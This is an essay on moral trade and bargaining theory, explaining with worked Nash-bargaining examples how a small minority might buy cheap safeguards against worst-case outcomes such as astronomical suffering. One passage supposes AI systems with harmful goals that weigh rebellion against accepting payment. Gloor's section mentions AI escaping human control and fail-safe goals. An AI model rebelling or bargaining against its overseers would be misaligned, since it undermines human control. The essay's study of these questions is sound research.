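# How a small minority can prevent worst-case outcomes through cheap compromises

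## The claim and the bargaining ideas behind it

Moral trade is an exchange between people with different moral views that leaves the world better by the standards of each. Since about 2013, a small group of philosophers and researchers has combined this idea with bargaining theory. They conclude that the few people who care intensely about preventing a catastrophe may succeed even when others hold nearly all the power, because those others may have to give up very little to prevent it.

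In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) introduces such exchanges with an example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of animals in the meat industry. Paul gives 10 percent of his income to organisations that help people in poor countries. He eats meat because he finds it a bit more convenient and does not think animals count morally. Each is frustrated that the other will not do more, so they agree that Paul will give up meat and Victoria will start giving 1 percent of her income to fight global poverty. Either can leave the deal at any time, and they check in with each other about it once a year.

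By Paul's values the world has improved, because several hundred dollars a year now go to the poor in return for an inconvenience he would never have accepted for the animals' sake. Victoria used to give about $100 a year to poverty charities and would not have given 1 percent for that cause alone. In return for the extra money, she gets a second vegetarian, which roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering. Neither has persuaded the other. The deal works because meat matters a great deal to Victoria and hardly at all to Paul.

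Ord's formal definition is somewhat wider than the example. It covers any trade that differences in the parties' moral views make possible, including "mixed" cases in which one side gains morally and the other gains money. It excludes a trade in which two charities swap a car for a website redesign, because their different needs explain the trade whatever their moral views are.

### Three routes to protection

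In the claim, a concerned minority takes Victoria's place and a majority takes Paul's. The minority would give up much to prevent some worst-case outcome. The majority holds most of the power and cares little about that outcome, but its members need not agree on anything else. A protective measure is a step that makes the outcome less likely or less bad, and that the majority must take or permit. The claim is that the minority can often prevent the outcome despite its weakness, because the majority gives up so little by accepting the measure that it will do so for a small return or for none.

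Most of the disagreement is about whether the word "often" belongs in the claim, which is an empirical question. What the minority needs also depends on how the measure comes about.

A minority can pay for the concessions it wants. Ord points out that Victoria could skip the deal with Paul and offer money to people who are already half inclined to give up meat. Some of them would consider themselves better off accepting a sum that Victoria would consider well spent. The payment can be anything the majority wants, including support on unrelated matters or a share of future resources. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, applies this reasoning to digital minds. If improving their welfare is cheap enough, the few people who care about it could bargain for it with an indifferent majority.

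The majority may also act out of its own mild concern. In *S-risk FAQ*, an introduction to risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, Baumann (2017) observes that virtually everyone would rather avoid involuntary suffering, all else equal. If the majority has to give up little enough, that weak preference is sufficient reason for it to act. The minority then only needs to notice the danger, work out what to do about it and ask the majority to do it.

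Finally, the minority may hold a vote or a veto, so that refusing its request would hurt the majority. Ord's example is an independent senator, or the leader of a small single-issue party, who holds the balance of power. Such politicians commonly support several of the government's major bills in exchange for one new policy on the matter they care about most. This resembles payment, since the senator gives something in return. But the senator's leverage comes from how the chamber's seats are divided, and it may have little to do with how many people share the senator's view or how much money those people have.

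### What makes a bargain acceptable

Bargaining theory starts from the *disagreement point*, which is what each side gets, or can expect, if they reach no bargain. For Victoria and Paul, this means carrying on as before, with Paul eating meat and Victoria giving $100. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes things better by one side's values and no worse by the other's. An arrangement is *Pareto optimal* when no such improvement is possible.

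Ord plots the possible arrangements on a graph, with one party's valuation on each axis. Some arrangements are Pareto optimal but worse for one party than the disagreement point, so that party would refuse them. The *acceptable bargains* are the arrangements that each party values at least as highly as the disagreement point.

This set can look empty when it is not. Ord imagines two people who each plan to spend Sunday afternoon on their own project. They would achieve more together, but each would slightly rather work alone than help with the other's project. If the situation recurs every week, they can take turns. If it comes up only once, they can toss a coin to decide which project to work on together, or one can redirect some charitable giving to the other's favourite charity as a side payment. Either approach can create an option that both prefer to working separately. The majority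 may therefore accept a measure as part of a package even if it would reject that measure by itself.

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik 2013) illustrates these terms with a conflict between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals even if most habitats disappear. Each side values its own complete victory at 100 and its complete defeat at 0. Suppose the two sides fight for total control and the welfarists' chance of winning, called their *power share*, p, is 20 percent. The disagreement point is then 20 for the welfarists and 80 for the ecologists.

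Compromise can be better than fighting because the two sides' goals only partly conflict. The ecologists may care more about the variety of species and about large animals than about the sheer number of insects, so the welfarists can ask first for the changes that the ecologists mind least. Tomasik represents this with a curve: when the welfarists get a value of W, the best the ecologists can get is 100 − W²/100. The welfarists' first 10 points lower the ecologists' best value by 1 point, while their last 10 would lower it by 19. The curve is hypothetical and has no data behind it, but its shape illustrates the main claim, that a side asking only for what it wants most may be satisfied with little loss to the other.

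Both sides would accept any bargain on the curve that gives the welfarists between 20, where the ecologists take the entire gain, and about 44.7, where the welfarists take it all. Tomasik chooses among these bargains using the *Nash bargaining solution*, which selects the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point.

| Welfarists get | Ecologists get | Welfarists' gain over 20 | Ecologists' gain over 80 | Product of the gains |
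|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 30 | 91 | 10 | 11 | 110 |
| 34 | 88.4 | 14 | 8.4 | 118 |
| 40 | 84 | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| 44.7 | 80 | 24.7 | 0 | 0 |

The product is highest at about 34 for the welfarists and 88 for the ecologists (solving exactly gives 33.3 and 88.9). A faction with a one-in-five chance of winning is guaranteed a third of what it wants, and the stronger faction also does better than it would by fighting.

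Tomasik notes that every split in the table is stable in a weak sense, because if one side insists on its share, the other can only take what remains or wreck the deal. Nash's rule picks out one split, but rules based on different axioms pick out others, so the result should not be read as a forecast of where real negotiators would settle. We can be much more confident that acceptable bargains exist than that the gains would be divided in any particular way.

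The terms of the compromise also depend heavily on the disagreement point. If the welfarists had a better chance of winning the fight, they would get more from the compromise, and Tomasik accepts that bargains of this kind reward power whether or not we find that fair. A party can also get more if it is able to make the other side's fallback worse. That gives people a reason to make a *threat*, a commitment to make things worse for another party unless it concedes something.

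### What counts as a worst-case outcome

A worst-case outcome here means one that is far worse by the minority's values than the ordinary ways in which things go badly. Almost everyone wants to avoid familiar catastrophes such as nuclear war and pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, base the case for preventing them on standard cost-benefit analysis, which requires no special concern for the far future. Baumann (2020) separates outcomes that are bad for everyone from those that are bad only for a minority who care strongly about the suffering of animals or artificial minds. Bargaining by a minority is mainly useful for preventing the second kind.

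Factory farming is an everyday example. According to DiGiovanni, in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, the number of land animals killed for meat each year rose from at least 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion by 2020. To someone with Victoria's values this is a catastrophe already under way, while to someone with Paul's it is a matter of convenience. It is also difficult for an optimist to explain, because the industry grew even though most people dislike cruelty to animals at least a little. Baumann's FAQ concludes that people tend to adopt the most economically efficient solution to a problem, often without regard to the suffering it involves. Either protecting animals cost more than it appears to have, or the low cost was not enough to persuade people to do it.

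Most of the literature, however, grew out of concern about suffering risks, or *s-risks*. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) defines them as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where significance is relative to expected future suffering. Baumann also defines an s-risk more plainly, as an event that would cause far more suffering than the Earth has seen in its whole history. The plainer definition is easier to bargain over because its threshold does not change when someone revises a forecast of future suffering.

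An example from the Center on Long-Term Risk shows why a majority might care little about such an event. In a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals, the event adds 10²⁵ unhappy ones, or one for every ten billion happy ones. People who judge the future by its overall balance of happiness would consider this negligible, while those who give priority to preventing suffering would consider it the worst thing that has ever happened.

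DiGiovanni sorts s-risks by cause. Incidental s-risks would be by-products of large projects, such as running detailed simulations of evolution. In agential s-risks, someone would cause the suffering on purpose. Natural s-risks would arise without anyone's intervention, as the suffering of wild animals does now. The claim about cheap compromises fits incidental harms best, because the majority wants the project but has no desire for the suffering. It fits agential harms badly, because a person who wants others to suffer loses what the minority gains.

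Baumann (2020) also explains why a minority might settle for much less than complete victory. He compares three futures: one free of severe suffering, one with about as much as today, and one with suffering on an astronomical scale. People with a "worst-case focus" think that going from today's level to the astronomical one would be far worse than going from none to today's level. If they are right, a measure that rules out only the astronomical future gives the minority most of what it could hope for. The *protected value*, s, is how good majority rule with the measure in place is for the minority, on a scale from 0 (the worst-case outcome) to 1 (the minority's complete victory). Baumann endorses the worst-case focus only in moderation, since he is unsure how much future suffering lies in the extreme scenarios.

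### Where the idea came from

In 2008 Ord proposed an early version of the idea, in which charities on opposite sides of the gun-control and abortion debates would cancel out part of their spending and give the money to a cause that both support. In a July 2013 essay, Tomasik quoted the proposal and extended its reasoning to factions competing for control of the long-term future. He wrote that the essay drew heavily on the ideas of the researcher Carl Shulman. The Center on Long-Term Risk credits another 2013 essay by Tomasik with essentially coining the term s-risk.

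Ord's 2015 article set out the general theory and brought it into academic philosophy, though its examples are friends, voters and donors. In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) argued for "fail-safe" measures against the worst results of artificial intelligence, partly on the grounds that people with many different values could support them. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) also discussed trade between moral views, and treated threats as a serious obstacle to it. This literature is small. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group devoted to s-risks, published much of it, and several of the papers draw on one another.

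### Three views and three questions

This work has produced three views. One is that even a small share of power can secure protection, because the minority can offer the majority something it values more than what it gives up by adopting the protective measure. Another is that such trades are mostly unnecessary because the majority's own weak concern is enough. Pessimists reply that bargaining exposes those who care most to extortion, because anyone who learns how much the minority would give up to avert an outcome has a reason to threaten to bring it about.

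The first question is how much the majority would lose by adopting the protective measure. The *cost share*, c, is that loss as a fraction of what the majority values. *Mild concern*, d, is the fraction it would give up unprompted to avoid the worst-case outcome. If d exceeds c, the majority has enough reason to act without the minority. Otherwise, the minority has to make up the difference. Whether it can depends on the second question, how much power a small minority has, which varies with the rules by which a society makes decisions. The last question is whether people make such deals when they are available, and keep them afterwards.

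## The case that a small share of power can buy protection

When the majority's concern is too mild to make it act, the minority has to offer something in return for protection. It could, for example, offer to stop competing for control. Even a group that would almost certainly lose has some chance of winning, and the majority would give up something to remove that risk. The optimistic argument is that removing even a very small risk may be worth more to the majority than what it would give up by adopting the protective measure.

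### When both sides accept

The argument can be written as a short calculation that simplifies Tomasik's model of competing factions, though he does not state it in this form. Suppose that without a deal the two sides fight for complete control, and the minority wins with probability p. Each side values its own complete victory at 1. The majority values complete defeat at 0, so it expects 1 − p from the fight. The calculation assumes that majority rule without the measure leads to the worst-case outcome, which the minority values at 0, so the minority expects p.

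Now suppose the minority gives up the fight in return for the measure. The majority governs but loses the cost share, which leaves it with 1 − c. The minority gets the protected value, s. The majority accepts if 1 − c is at least 1 − p, which means that c is no greater than p. The minority accepts if s is at least p. Both accept when

c ≤ p ≤ s.

Suppose a minority has a 2 percent chance of winning, and the majority could adopt a protective measure by giving up half a percent of what it values. With the measure in place, majority rule would be 90 percent as good for the minority as complete victory.

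| | Without a deal | With the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.98 | 0.995 |
| Minority | 0.02 | 0.9 |

The majority gains because it accepts a certain loss of half a percent instead of a 2 percent risk of losing everything, and the minority gains far more by its own standards.

For a weak minority, the condition p ≤ s is easy to meet, since almost any useful measure is better than a 2 percent chance of victory. Whether a deal is possible therefore depends mainly on whether c is below p. A minority with p = 0.02 can obtain measures that require the majority to give up as much as 2 percent in total, so four measures of half a percent each would reach its limit. The minority can trade its chance of winning like property because, as Tomasik explains, a faction that is indifferent to risk values a 2 percent chance of controlling all future resources the same as certain control of 2 percent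 of them.

The calculation ignores the losses from fighting, which make a deal more attractive. Tomasik gives the example of two evenly matched bull seals competing for a harem of 100 cows, who could take 50 each and avoid the injuries. If a fight between our majority and minority would destroy 5 percent of whatever the winner gets, the majority expects only 0.98 × 0.95, or 0.931, and would give up almost 7 percent to avoid the fight. The 5 percent is invented, but a minority that can make a fight more destructive clearly has more to bargain with than its chance of winning, though using that ability to bargain is close to making a threat.

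A more serious problem is that many minorities have no chance of winning outright. Vegetarians in a country of meat-eaters do not have a 2 percent chance of imposing vegetarianism on everyone else. They have to bargain with money, votes or other help, so in their case p is better understood as the share of such resources they control. Tomasik suggests, without giving data, that each side's chance of winning might be roughly proportional to its financial, political, cultural and technological resources, along with its potential for growth.

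### Why an ordinary compromise is not enough

Tomasik's example of deep ecologists and animal welfarists shows how much a protective measure must achieve for the claim to hold. Each side starts with a 50 percent chance of complete victory, which gives it an expected value of 50 out of 100. The welfarists then propose to eliminate 60 percent of the wild animals that suffer, starting with those the ecologists care about least. They would keep some copies of everything to preserve diversity, and add robot animals and simulations designed not to suffer. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists would find this about 60 percent as good as complete victory. Each side would then have a certain 60 instead of a 50 percent chance of 100.

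If every point the welfarists gained were a point the ecologists lost, no compromise could leave both sides better off than fighting, unless at least one of them disliked risk. Tomasik illustrates this with a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser, each of which aims only to turn resources into its own product. They have nothing to gain from a deal until someone designs a staple with room for paperclips inside. The staple maximiser can then offer to include some paperclips in return for more than its normal share of resources, and both gain.

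On Tomasik's curve, when the welfarists have a 20 percent chance of winning, the product of the two sides' gains is (a − 20)(20 − a²/100), where *a* is what the welfarists get. The product is greatest when 3a² − 40a − 2000 = 0, which gives the welfarists a third of what they want. Solving the same problem for other power shares shows how much they get as they become weaker.

| Welfarists' chance of winning | Welfarists get (Nash) | Ecologists get (Nash) | Most the welfarists could get in any acceptable bargain |
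|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.8 | 63.1 | 70.7 |
| 20% | 33.3 | 88.9 | 44.7 |
| 2% | 8.9 | 99.2 | 14.1 |

With a 2 percent chance of winning, the welfarists get more than four times what they could expect from a fight, but still less than a tenth of what they want, which few people would call protection. On this curve, the ecologists would have to give up 81 for the welfarists to get 90, whereas in the earlier example the minority got 90 percent of what it wanted and the majority gave up half a percent.

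The claim about cheap compromises therefore holds only if the minority can get nearly everything it wants through a measure that the majority hardly notices. A minority with Baumann's worst-case focus could meet this condition, since it gets most of what it hopes for once the most extreme outcome is ruled out. The welfarists in Tomasik's example do not meet it, because the suffering they want to end is spread throughout the ecosystems that the ecologists want to keep.

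Even when c is below p, the minority may get only part of the measure if the majority can adopt it partially, with costs and benefits in proportion. With a power share of 0.02, the minority gets the full measure under the Nash solution if it costs 0.005, but only about 57 percent of it if the full measure costs 0.018. As a rule of thumb, a weak minority gets full protection under Nash's rule only if the measure costs no more than about half its power share.

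Other rules divide the gains differently. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that another set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain from any acceptable bargain. For the ecologists and the welfarists with a 20 percent chance, the result is 88.8 and 33.5, almost the same as under Nash's rule. For the measure that entails a loss of 0.005, the minority gets about 81 percent of the measure, while Nash's rule gives it all of it. A minority with a 2 percent chance of winning does very well under either rule, but it would be unwise to count on complete protection.

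### What strong feelings can buy

In Nash's solution, how strongly a group dreads an outcome does not affect the terms it gets. One of Nash's axioms is that the choice of units for either side's utility must not affect the result. If we multiply all of the welfarists' values by 1,000, every product of gains becomes 1,000 times larger, so the same bargain still has the largest product. A group that regards the worst-case outcome as an unlimited horror gets the same terms as one that mildly dislikes it, provided that they have the same power and would make the same choices among the possible deals and gambles.

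A group's strong feelings count only as far as the group will give up other things for them. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a multi-millionaire who wants to own every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. Museums hold some of the coins and a few owners refuse to sell for sentimental reasons, but he may still buy most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because he spends on coins what he could have spent on something else. Similarly, a minority that cares only about preventing the worst-case outcome can use all its power for that. An equally powerful minority that also wants lower taxes and a share of distant galaxies has to divide its power among all three goals.

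A different rule might give weight to how strongly each side cares. The blog post *Gains from trade* considers a republic that spans a galaxy and a slug that may own a single leaf. If we put both sides' preferences on a common scale from 0 to 1 and maximised the total, a sizeable part of the galaxy's production would go to the slug, and the republic would never agree to this. *Gains from trade* suggests giving less weight to a side's preferences the more that side would gain from controlling the other's decisions. The slug would gain a galaxy and the republic at most a leaf, so the republic's wishes would dominate.

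Commenters on the post soon found problems with this rule. If both sides value every unit of resources equally and one owns slightly more than the other, the richer side ends up with everything. I doubt that any rule based on how strongly each side feels would survive in practice, because the stronger side can reject terms it dislikes. The stronger side also can't check how strongly the weaker side feels, except by seeing what it will give up.

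One could object that such bargains depend on power and have nothing to do with justice. The animals or artificial minds that would suffer in the worst-case outcome have no power, so they count in the bargain only if someone with power cares about them. The philosopher Richard Braithwaite was more hopeful about connecting bargaining with justice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*, he argued in a 1954 lecture that many questions about distributive justice have the same structure as the bargaining problem, though his own example shows why that is uncomfortable.

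Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the trumpet on either side of a thin wall, and both are free to play during the same hour each evening. If they reach no agreement, both play at once, which is the worst outcome for Luke, though Matthew prefers it to silence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*, the Nash solution gives Luke 1/14 of the evenings and Matthew 13/14. Luke still gains a lot from this agreement because he much prefers hearing one instrument, even Matthew's, to hearing both. A concerned minority is in much the same position as Luke.

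Tomasik concedes the point. The objection is a good reason not to call the result fair, but not a reason for the minority to refuse it. In the earlier example, refusing would leave the beings it wants to protect with a 2 percent chance that the minority wins, instead of a measure 90 percent as good as victory.

The condition also does not depend on whether the minority's cause is good. Tomasik imagines a farmer called Joe who believes that African Americans should be slaves and does not want anyone to change his mind. Any compromise with Joe would be at least 99 percent against slavery, because opponents of slavery have far more power. They might also give him a couple of shirts in return for letting them persuade him. Joe cannot get what he wants because the majority would have to accept something it abhors. When the majority is indifferent, however, a cruel minority could get what it wants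 as easily as a kind one.

### How attitudes to risk change the price

The basic calculation treats the majority as indifferent to risk, so that it values a guaranteed 98 percent of all resources as highly as a 98 percent chance of getting all of them. Most people would prefer the guarantee, because they value additional resources less as they get richer. To see how much this matters, let c temporarily stand for the share of *resources* the majority gives up, and let the majority's utility depend on x, the share it keeps. The minority still has p = 0.02.

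| Majority's utility from a share x | Returns to resources | Largest share it would give up to avoid the fight |
|---|---|---|
| √x | Diminishing | about 4% |
| x | Constant | 2% |
| x² | Increasing | about 1% |

In each row, the majority compares its utility after the concession with 0.98, its expected utility from fighting. With square-root utility, for example, it accepts if √(1 − c) is at least 0.98, so c can be as high as 0.0396. A majority with diminishing returns will therefore concede about twice as much as one that is indifferent to risk, for the same reason that people buy insurance.

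Tomasik points out that insurance works even if only one side dislikes risk. An insurance company is not much bothered by a loss of a few million dollars, but its customers would be, so both gain from the policy. Similarly, a minority that dislikes risk will find a deal more attractive. Tomasik's example is an egoist who mainly wants one immortal copy of herself. She would much rather have a good chance of a deal that grants this wish than a tiny chance of controlling the whole future.

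Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI systems. It proposes training them to prefer, for example, a guaranteed $40 to a 50% chance of $100. If such a system turned out to have harmful goals, it would prefer a high chance of a modest payment to a low chance of a successful rebellion, so humans could in many circumstances pay it not to rebel. The AI is the weaker party in this deal, and it gives up its small chance of winning in exchange for the payment.

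Increasing returns make compromise harder. Tomasik describes an agent that thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. An even chance of getting all the matter there is, M, has an expected value of M²/2, while a guaranteed half is worth M²/4. The agent would rather gamble, so Tomasik concludes that compromise does not benefit such agents. He thinks they are rare but advises caution.

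His example establishes less than that, because it only shows the agent refusing an even split. In an even contest, the agent would accept a guaranteed share of about 71 percent of the matter instead of fighting. Two such agents could not both get 71 percent, so they would fight. But an agent with a 98 percent chance of winning, as in the last row of the table, would give up 1 percent of its resources to remove the risk of losing.

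Increasing returns are a bigger problem when the minority has them. A minority that wanted matter for the same purpose and had a 2 percent chance of getting all of it would not accept less than 14 percent of it. No majority in the table would give up that much. Small concessions therefore suit minorities that would be satisfied with a safeguard or a modest amount of resources.

### Buying painless algorithms and distant galaxies

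In Tomasik's main example of such a trade, many factions in the distant future may want to run learning programs that contain "suffering subroutines", parts of a computation that themselves suffer. Negative utilitarians, whose overriding aim is to reduce suffering, would regard these much as we regard pollution. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people harmed by pollution can sometimes bargain directly with the polluter. Tomasik suggests that negative utilitarians could similarly get the other factions to use slightly less efficient algorithms that do not suffer, in exchange for giving up stars and planets that they would otherwise have had some chance of controlling.

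Suppose the negative utilitarians can expect to control 2 percent of all resources, and that painless algorithms would use up half a percent of the resources everyone else controls. Fully compensating everyone else would take 0.49 percent of the total, which would leave the negative utilitarians with about three-quarters of their share. These figures are invented, and Tomasik does not estimate how many more resources a painless algorithm would need. If it used up 3 percent of everyone else's resources, full compensation would take more than the negative utilitarians have.

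Offering money can also backfire. Tomasik notes that people who hold something sacred seem to become less willing to compromise on it when offered money. They are more open to compromise when the other side concedes something it holds sacred. A minority may therefore have to find out what kind of offer the majority will accept, as well as how large it must be.

A partial ban may be less burdensome than a complete one. In another of Tomasik's examples, a robotics company trains its robots with an algorithm that is extremely effective but makes them suffer. Campaigners want a law against it, and after a long fight the legislature allows the company to use the algorithm only when it can show an ethics committee a clear need. The exemption reduces the burden on the company, but it also weakens the protection for the robots. The compromise is good for the campaigners if the company needs the algorithm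 only occasionally, but not if the committee approves every request.

Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example of a division in which each side gives up little that it values. Suppose most people hold fairly ordinary moral views and would be almost completely satisfied if the Milky Way became a common-sense utopia. A smaller group consists of total utilitarians, who want the sum of everyone's wellbeing to be as large as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the total utilitarians take every other galaxy within reach, each side gets a future close to the best it could hope for. The majority gives up nearly all the matter in the accessible universe, but it had little use for that matter. Moorhouse and MacAskill's example of digital minds depends on the same difference in values.

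The Forethought essay assumes that at least one person in a million, weighted by power, is committed to doing good on the correct moral view. Unweighted, that would be about 8,000 people today. Moorhouse and MacAskill stipulate this minimum to set where the argument applies, and do not derive it from a bargaining model. Under the condition c ≤ p, a group with a millionth of the power can secure only measures that require the majority to give up no more than a millionth of what it values. That may be enough to secure galaxies that nobody else wants, but many ordinary safety measures would require the majority to give up more.

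Forethought's later essay *The value of moral diversity* describes an auction in which such a small group might succeed. "Easygoers" bid up the price of the Milky Way and its neighbours but ignore the distant galaxies, which go cheaply to two rarer types. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill the universe with flourishing beings, and "rivals" want the same galaxies for incompatible purposes. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals with equal resources on average, the bodhisattvas get B/(B + R) of the distant galaxies. This share is half if each type makes up one in 10,000 people, and one-eleventh if rivals are ten times as common as bodhisattvas.

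In this auction, what the bodhisattvas get depends on how many other people want the same resources, not on how many easygoers there are. The author guesses that between 1 in a million and 1 in 4 people are bodhisattvas, and warns that the results are very sensitive to such guesses. If more than about 10 percent of those with power are rivals for the resources, a few highly committed people no longer add much.

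Owning galaxies also helps people who want to prevent astronomical suffering much less than it helps people who want to create something good. People can create good things in the galaxies they own, but someone else can still cause astronomical suffering in the others. Preventing it requires an agreement that covers every owner, as in Tomasik's purchase of painless algorithms. An owner whose plans depend on the suffering could demand a great deal in return or refuse altogether. The division of galaxies shows that people may ask little for things they do not want, but it is weaker evidence that they will all accept restrictions on what they keep.

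### Whether to sell now or wait

The Forethought essay mostly places this bargaining before people settle space widely, when the parties would trade claims to resources that nobody has reached yet. A minority that expects to grow might regret agreeing so early. Tomasik raises this worry about his own cause, the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering. The movement is small, but he thinks it could become much larger, so he would not compromise early for too little in return.

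He compares the decision to that of startup founders who receive an offer for their company. Google offered $5.75 billion for Groupon in 2010. Groupon refused, and by 2012 its market value was lower than the offer.

In principle, the power share already allows for growth, since it measures the chance of eventually winning, so it would be a mistake to base the terms of a deal on the minority's present size. But even a minority that is likely to grow may do better to make a deal early if the measure on offer is good enough. Suppose our minority can secure a protected value of 0.9 today. If it waits, it has an even chance of becoming strong enough to get everything it wants. Otherwise its power share falls to 0.001, which is too small to secure a measure that requires 0.005. Waiting is then worth about 0.5, so the minority should take the deal. If today's measure offered a protected value of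 only 0.3, it should wait. The worry about making a deal too early is therefore a good reason to reject weak measures, but not ones that prevent most of what the minority fears.

Compromise may also become harder to reach over time. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people who bargain today might get most of what they want from goods that matter less to them as they acquire more. Once they are very rich and have plenty of those goods, they may want things whose value does not diminish, and they will be harder to satisfy. People today also do not know what they would want after long reflection, which may make them more willing to commit to a widely accepted way of settling moral questions than they would be once they knew.

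A catastrophe could take away the chance to bargain. Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) argues that wars, and disasters that make war more likely, could push countries into a race to build artificial general intelligence when they might otherwise have cooperated. The paper's rough guess is that a future shaped by such a race could be 10 percent to 1,000 percent worse than one shaped by slower, more cautious development. That range is too wide to show how much a compromise is worth, but the argument suggests that a minority that waits risks losing its chance to bargain as well as its popularity.

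Some deals spare a minority the choice between settling now and waiting until it is stronger. If it offers money, or votes on other matters, in exchange for a measure, it can keep recruiting and seek more once it has grown.

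## The case that weak concern in the majority is enough

In the deals described so far, the majority is assumed to be indifferent to the worst-case outcome, so the minority has to offer something in return for protection. Few real majorities are that indifferent, and if their concern outweighs what they would have to give up for a protective measure, the minority only has to design the measure and propose it. Even a group with no power could succeed this way, provided that the decision-makers share that concern.

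### Adding mild concern to the calculation

The majority values its own rule at 1, or at 1 − d if that rule leads to the worst-case outcome, where d is its mild concern about that outcome. Adopting the protective measure leaves it with 1 − c, so it adopts the measure without any deal when c ≤ d.

If c is larger than d, a majority that won the fight would not adopt the measure. It therefore expects (1 − p)(1 − d) from fighting, because it first has to win and then has to live with an outcome it mildly dislikes. A deal that ends the fight in return for the measure gives it 1 − c. It accepts when this is at least as much, which means that

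c ≤ p + d − pd.

If the minority again has a power share of 2 percent, and the majority would give up 0.4 percent of what it values to avoid the outcome, then p = 0.02 and d = 0.004. The limit is 0.02 + 0.004 − 0.00008, or about 2.39 percent.

| Cost share | Majority's value with the measure | Majority's alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.997 | 0.996 (ruling without the measure) | Adopts it unprompted |
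| 1% | 0.990 | 0.976 (fighting) | Accepts a deal |
| 2.3% | 0.977 | 0.976 (fighting) | Accepts a deal, narrowly |
| 3% | 0.970 | 0.976 (fighting) | Refuses |

The majority would give up 2.3 percent for the measure only if it had some concern and also faced a risk of defeat. A majority with no concern would refuse, because ending a 2 percent risk of defeat is not worth 2.3 percent. A mildly concerned majority facing a powerless minority would also refuse, because it would give up only 0.4 percent.

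The condition is equivalent to (c − d)/(1 − d) ≤ p, so the minority has to make up only the part of the cost that a mildly concerned majority would not bear anyway. A narrow margin still weakens the protection. If the majority can adopt the 2.3 percent measure in part, and the full measure has a protected value of 0.9, Nash's rule gives the minority only about 54 percent of the measure.

A mildly concerned majority also has a reason to hide its concern. It would adopt a measure that costs 0.3 percent without compensation, but it would do even better if the minority paid. A minority that starts by offering payment may end up paying for something the majority would have done if asked. It seems sensible to ask first, at least when a refusal does no lasting damage.

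### Gloor's fail-safe measures

Gloor argues that it is easier to avoid a set of bad outcomes than to bring about one very specific good outcome. His example is the development of an AI system powerful enough to determine the future. For a utopia, the right people must build it first, know how to give it good values, and have a satisfactory description of those values. As a fourth step, they might also need to settle difficult questions about how the AI makes decisions and guard against failures that are hard to foresee. If these four steps were independent and each had an even chance of success, all four would succeed only one time in 16. Preventing the worst outcomes requires less, since even if every step fails, an AI that causes little suffering still counts as a success for this purpose.

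The argument depends on how the AI fails, because narrowly missing the target can be worse than missing it by a lot. Gloor imagines developers who try to specify conditions that are good for sentient beings but make a mistake, so that the AI fills the universe with miserable creatures. An AI with no interest in sentient beings might cause suffering only as a by-product of its other activities. A measure may therefore require the majority to give up almost nothing and still be hard to design, and the minority has to do the designing.

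One of Gloor's proposals is for developers to give the AI a *backup goal*, which is simpler and less ambitious than its main goal and takes over if the main goal fails certain safety criteria. He thinks it would be difficult to get people with different values to agree on the criteria, and to make the backup take over in the right circumstances and no others.

He also suggests *dummy goals* for early research, when developers are testing how capable a system is and do not yet care much what it pursues. A dummy goal should be easy to program and interesting enough to test general intelligence. It should also lead to a decent outcome in the unlikely event that the system rapidly improves itself beyond human control. Researchers have to test their systems on something, so choosing a harmless goal might take very little extra effort.

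Gloor doubts that the most dangerous projects would cooperate. He expects safety nets to be easiest to introduce among researchers who already know the risks, and harder in projects that take no safety precautions, because someone would have to get their researchers to care. This is a serious difficulty for the view that mild concern is enough, because the projects most likely to cause the outcome may be those whose researchers are least concerned about it. Dummy goals reduce c for such a project, but d may be close to zero as well, because its researchers think the danger very unlikely.

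### Common ground between moral views

Gloor describes fail-safe measures as good, or at worst "unobjectionable", by the standards of virtually all other value systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2016 paper supports a similar conclusion by comparing the future to a lottery. Working to prevent extinction is like buying more tickets, some of which lead to utopia and others to astronomical suffering, while working to prevent s-risks is like trying to remove the worst tickets. Someone who wants as many tickets as possible has no reason to object, since removing the worst ones raises the average value of the tickets they hold.

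Moral uncertainty can add to this support. Someone who is unsure which moral view is correct might give each plausible view seats in an imaginary parliament. Views that prioritize preventing suffering would hold some seats, so they would get some of that person's effort even without a majority.

A measure may also serve several aims at once. Keeping sadistic people out of power would reduce the risk of deliberate cruelty on a vast scale and protect people from ordinary tyranny. Better ways to settle conflicts would make both wars and s-risks less likely. Such measures could take nothing away from the majority's other goals, or even advance them, in which case the majority has sufficient reason to adopt them whatever it thinks about worst-case outcomes.

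The agreement is much weaker when a measure requires a real sacrifice. On nearly every moral view, less suffering is better if all else is equal, but this only shows that d is above zero. Someone who would give up a trillionth of what they value to prevent an s-risk agrees with the principle as fully as someone who would give up a tenth.

Participants in an online discussion of s-risks considered a modest bargain between two altruistic camps. Everyone who cares about the long-term future would spend a little time thinking about s-risks and take the easiest opportunities to reduce them. In return, people who give priority to suffering would do fewer things that make the destruction of the world more likely. The first camp would also gain because the second would have less reason to spread its values. This is moral trade, since each side gives something up, but neither has to give up much because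 each already has some sympathy for the other's aims. The proposal covers only people who already work to improve the long-term future, and they hold a small part of the world's power.

### What surveys show about public concern

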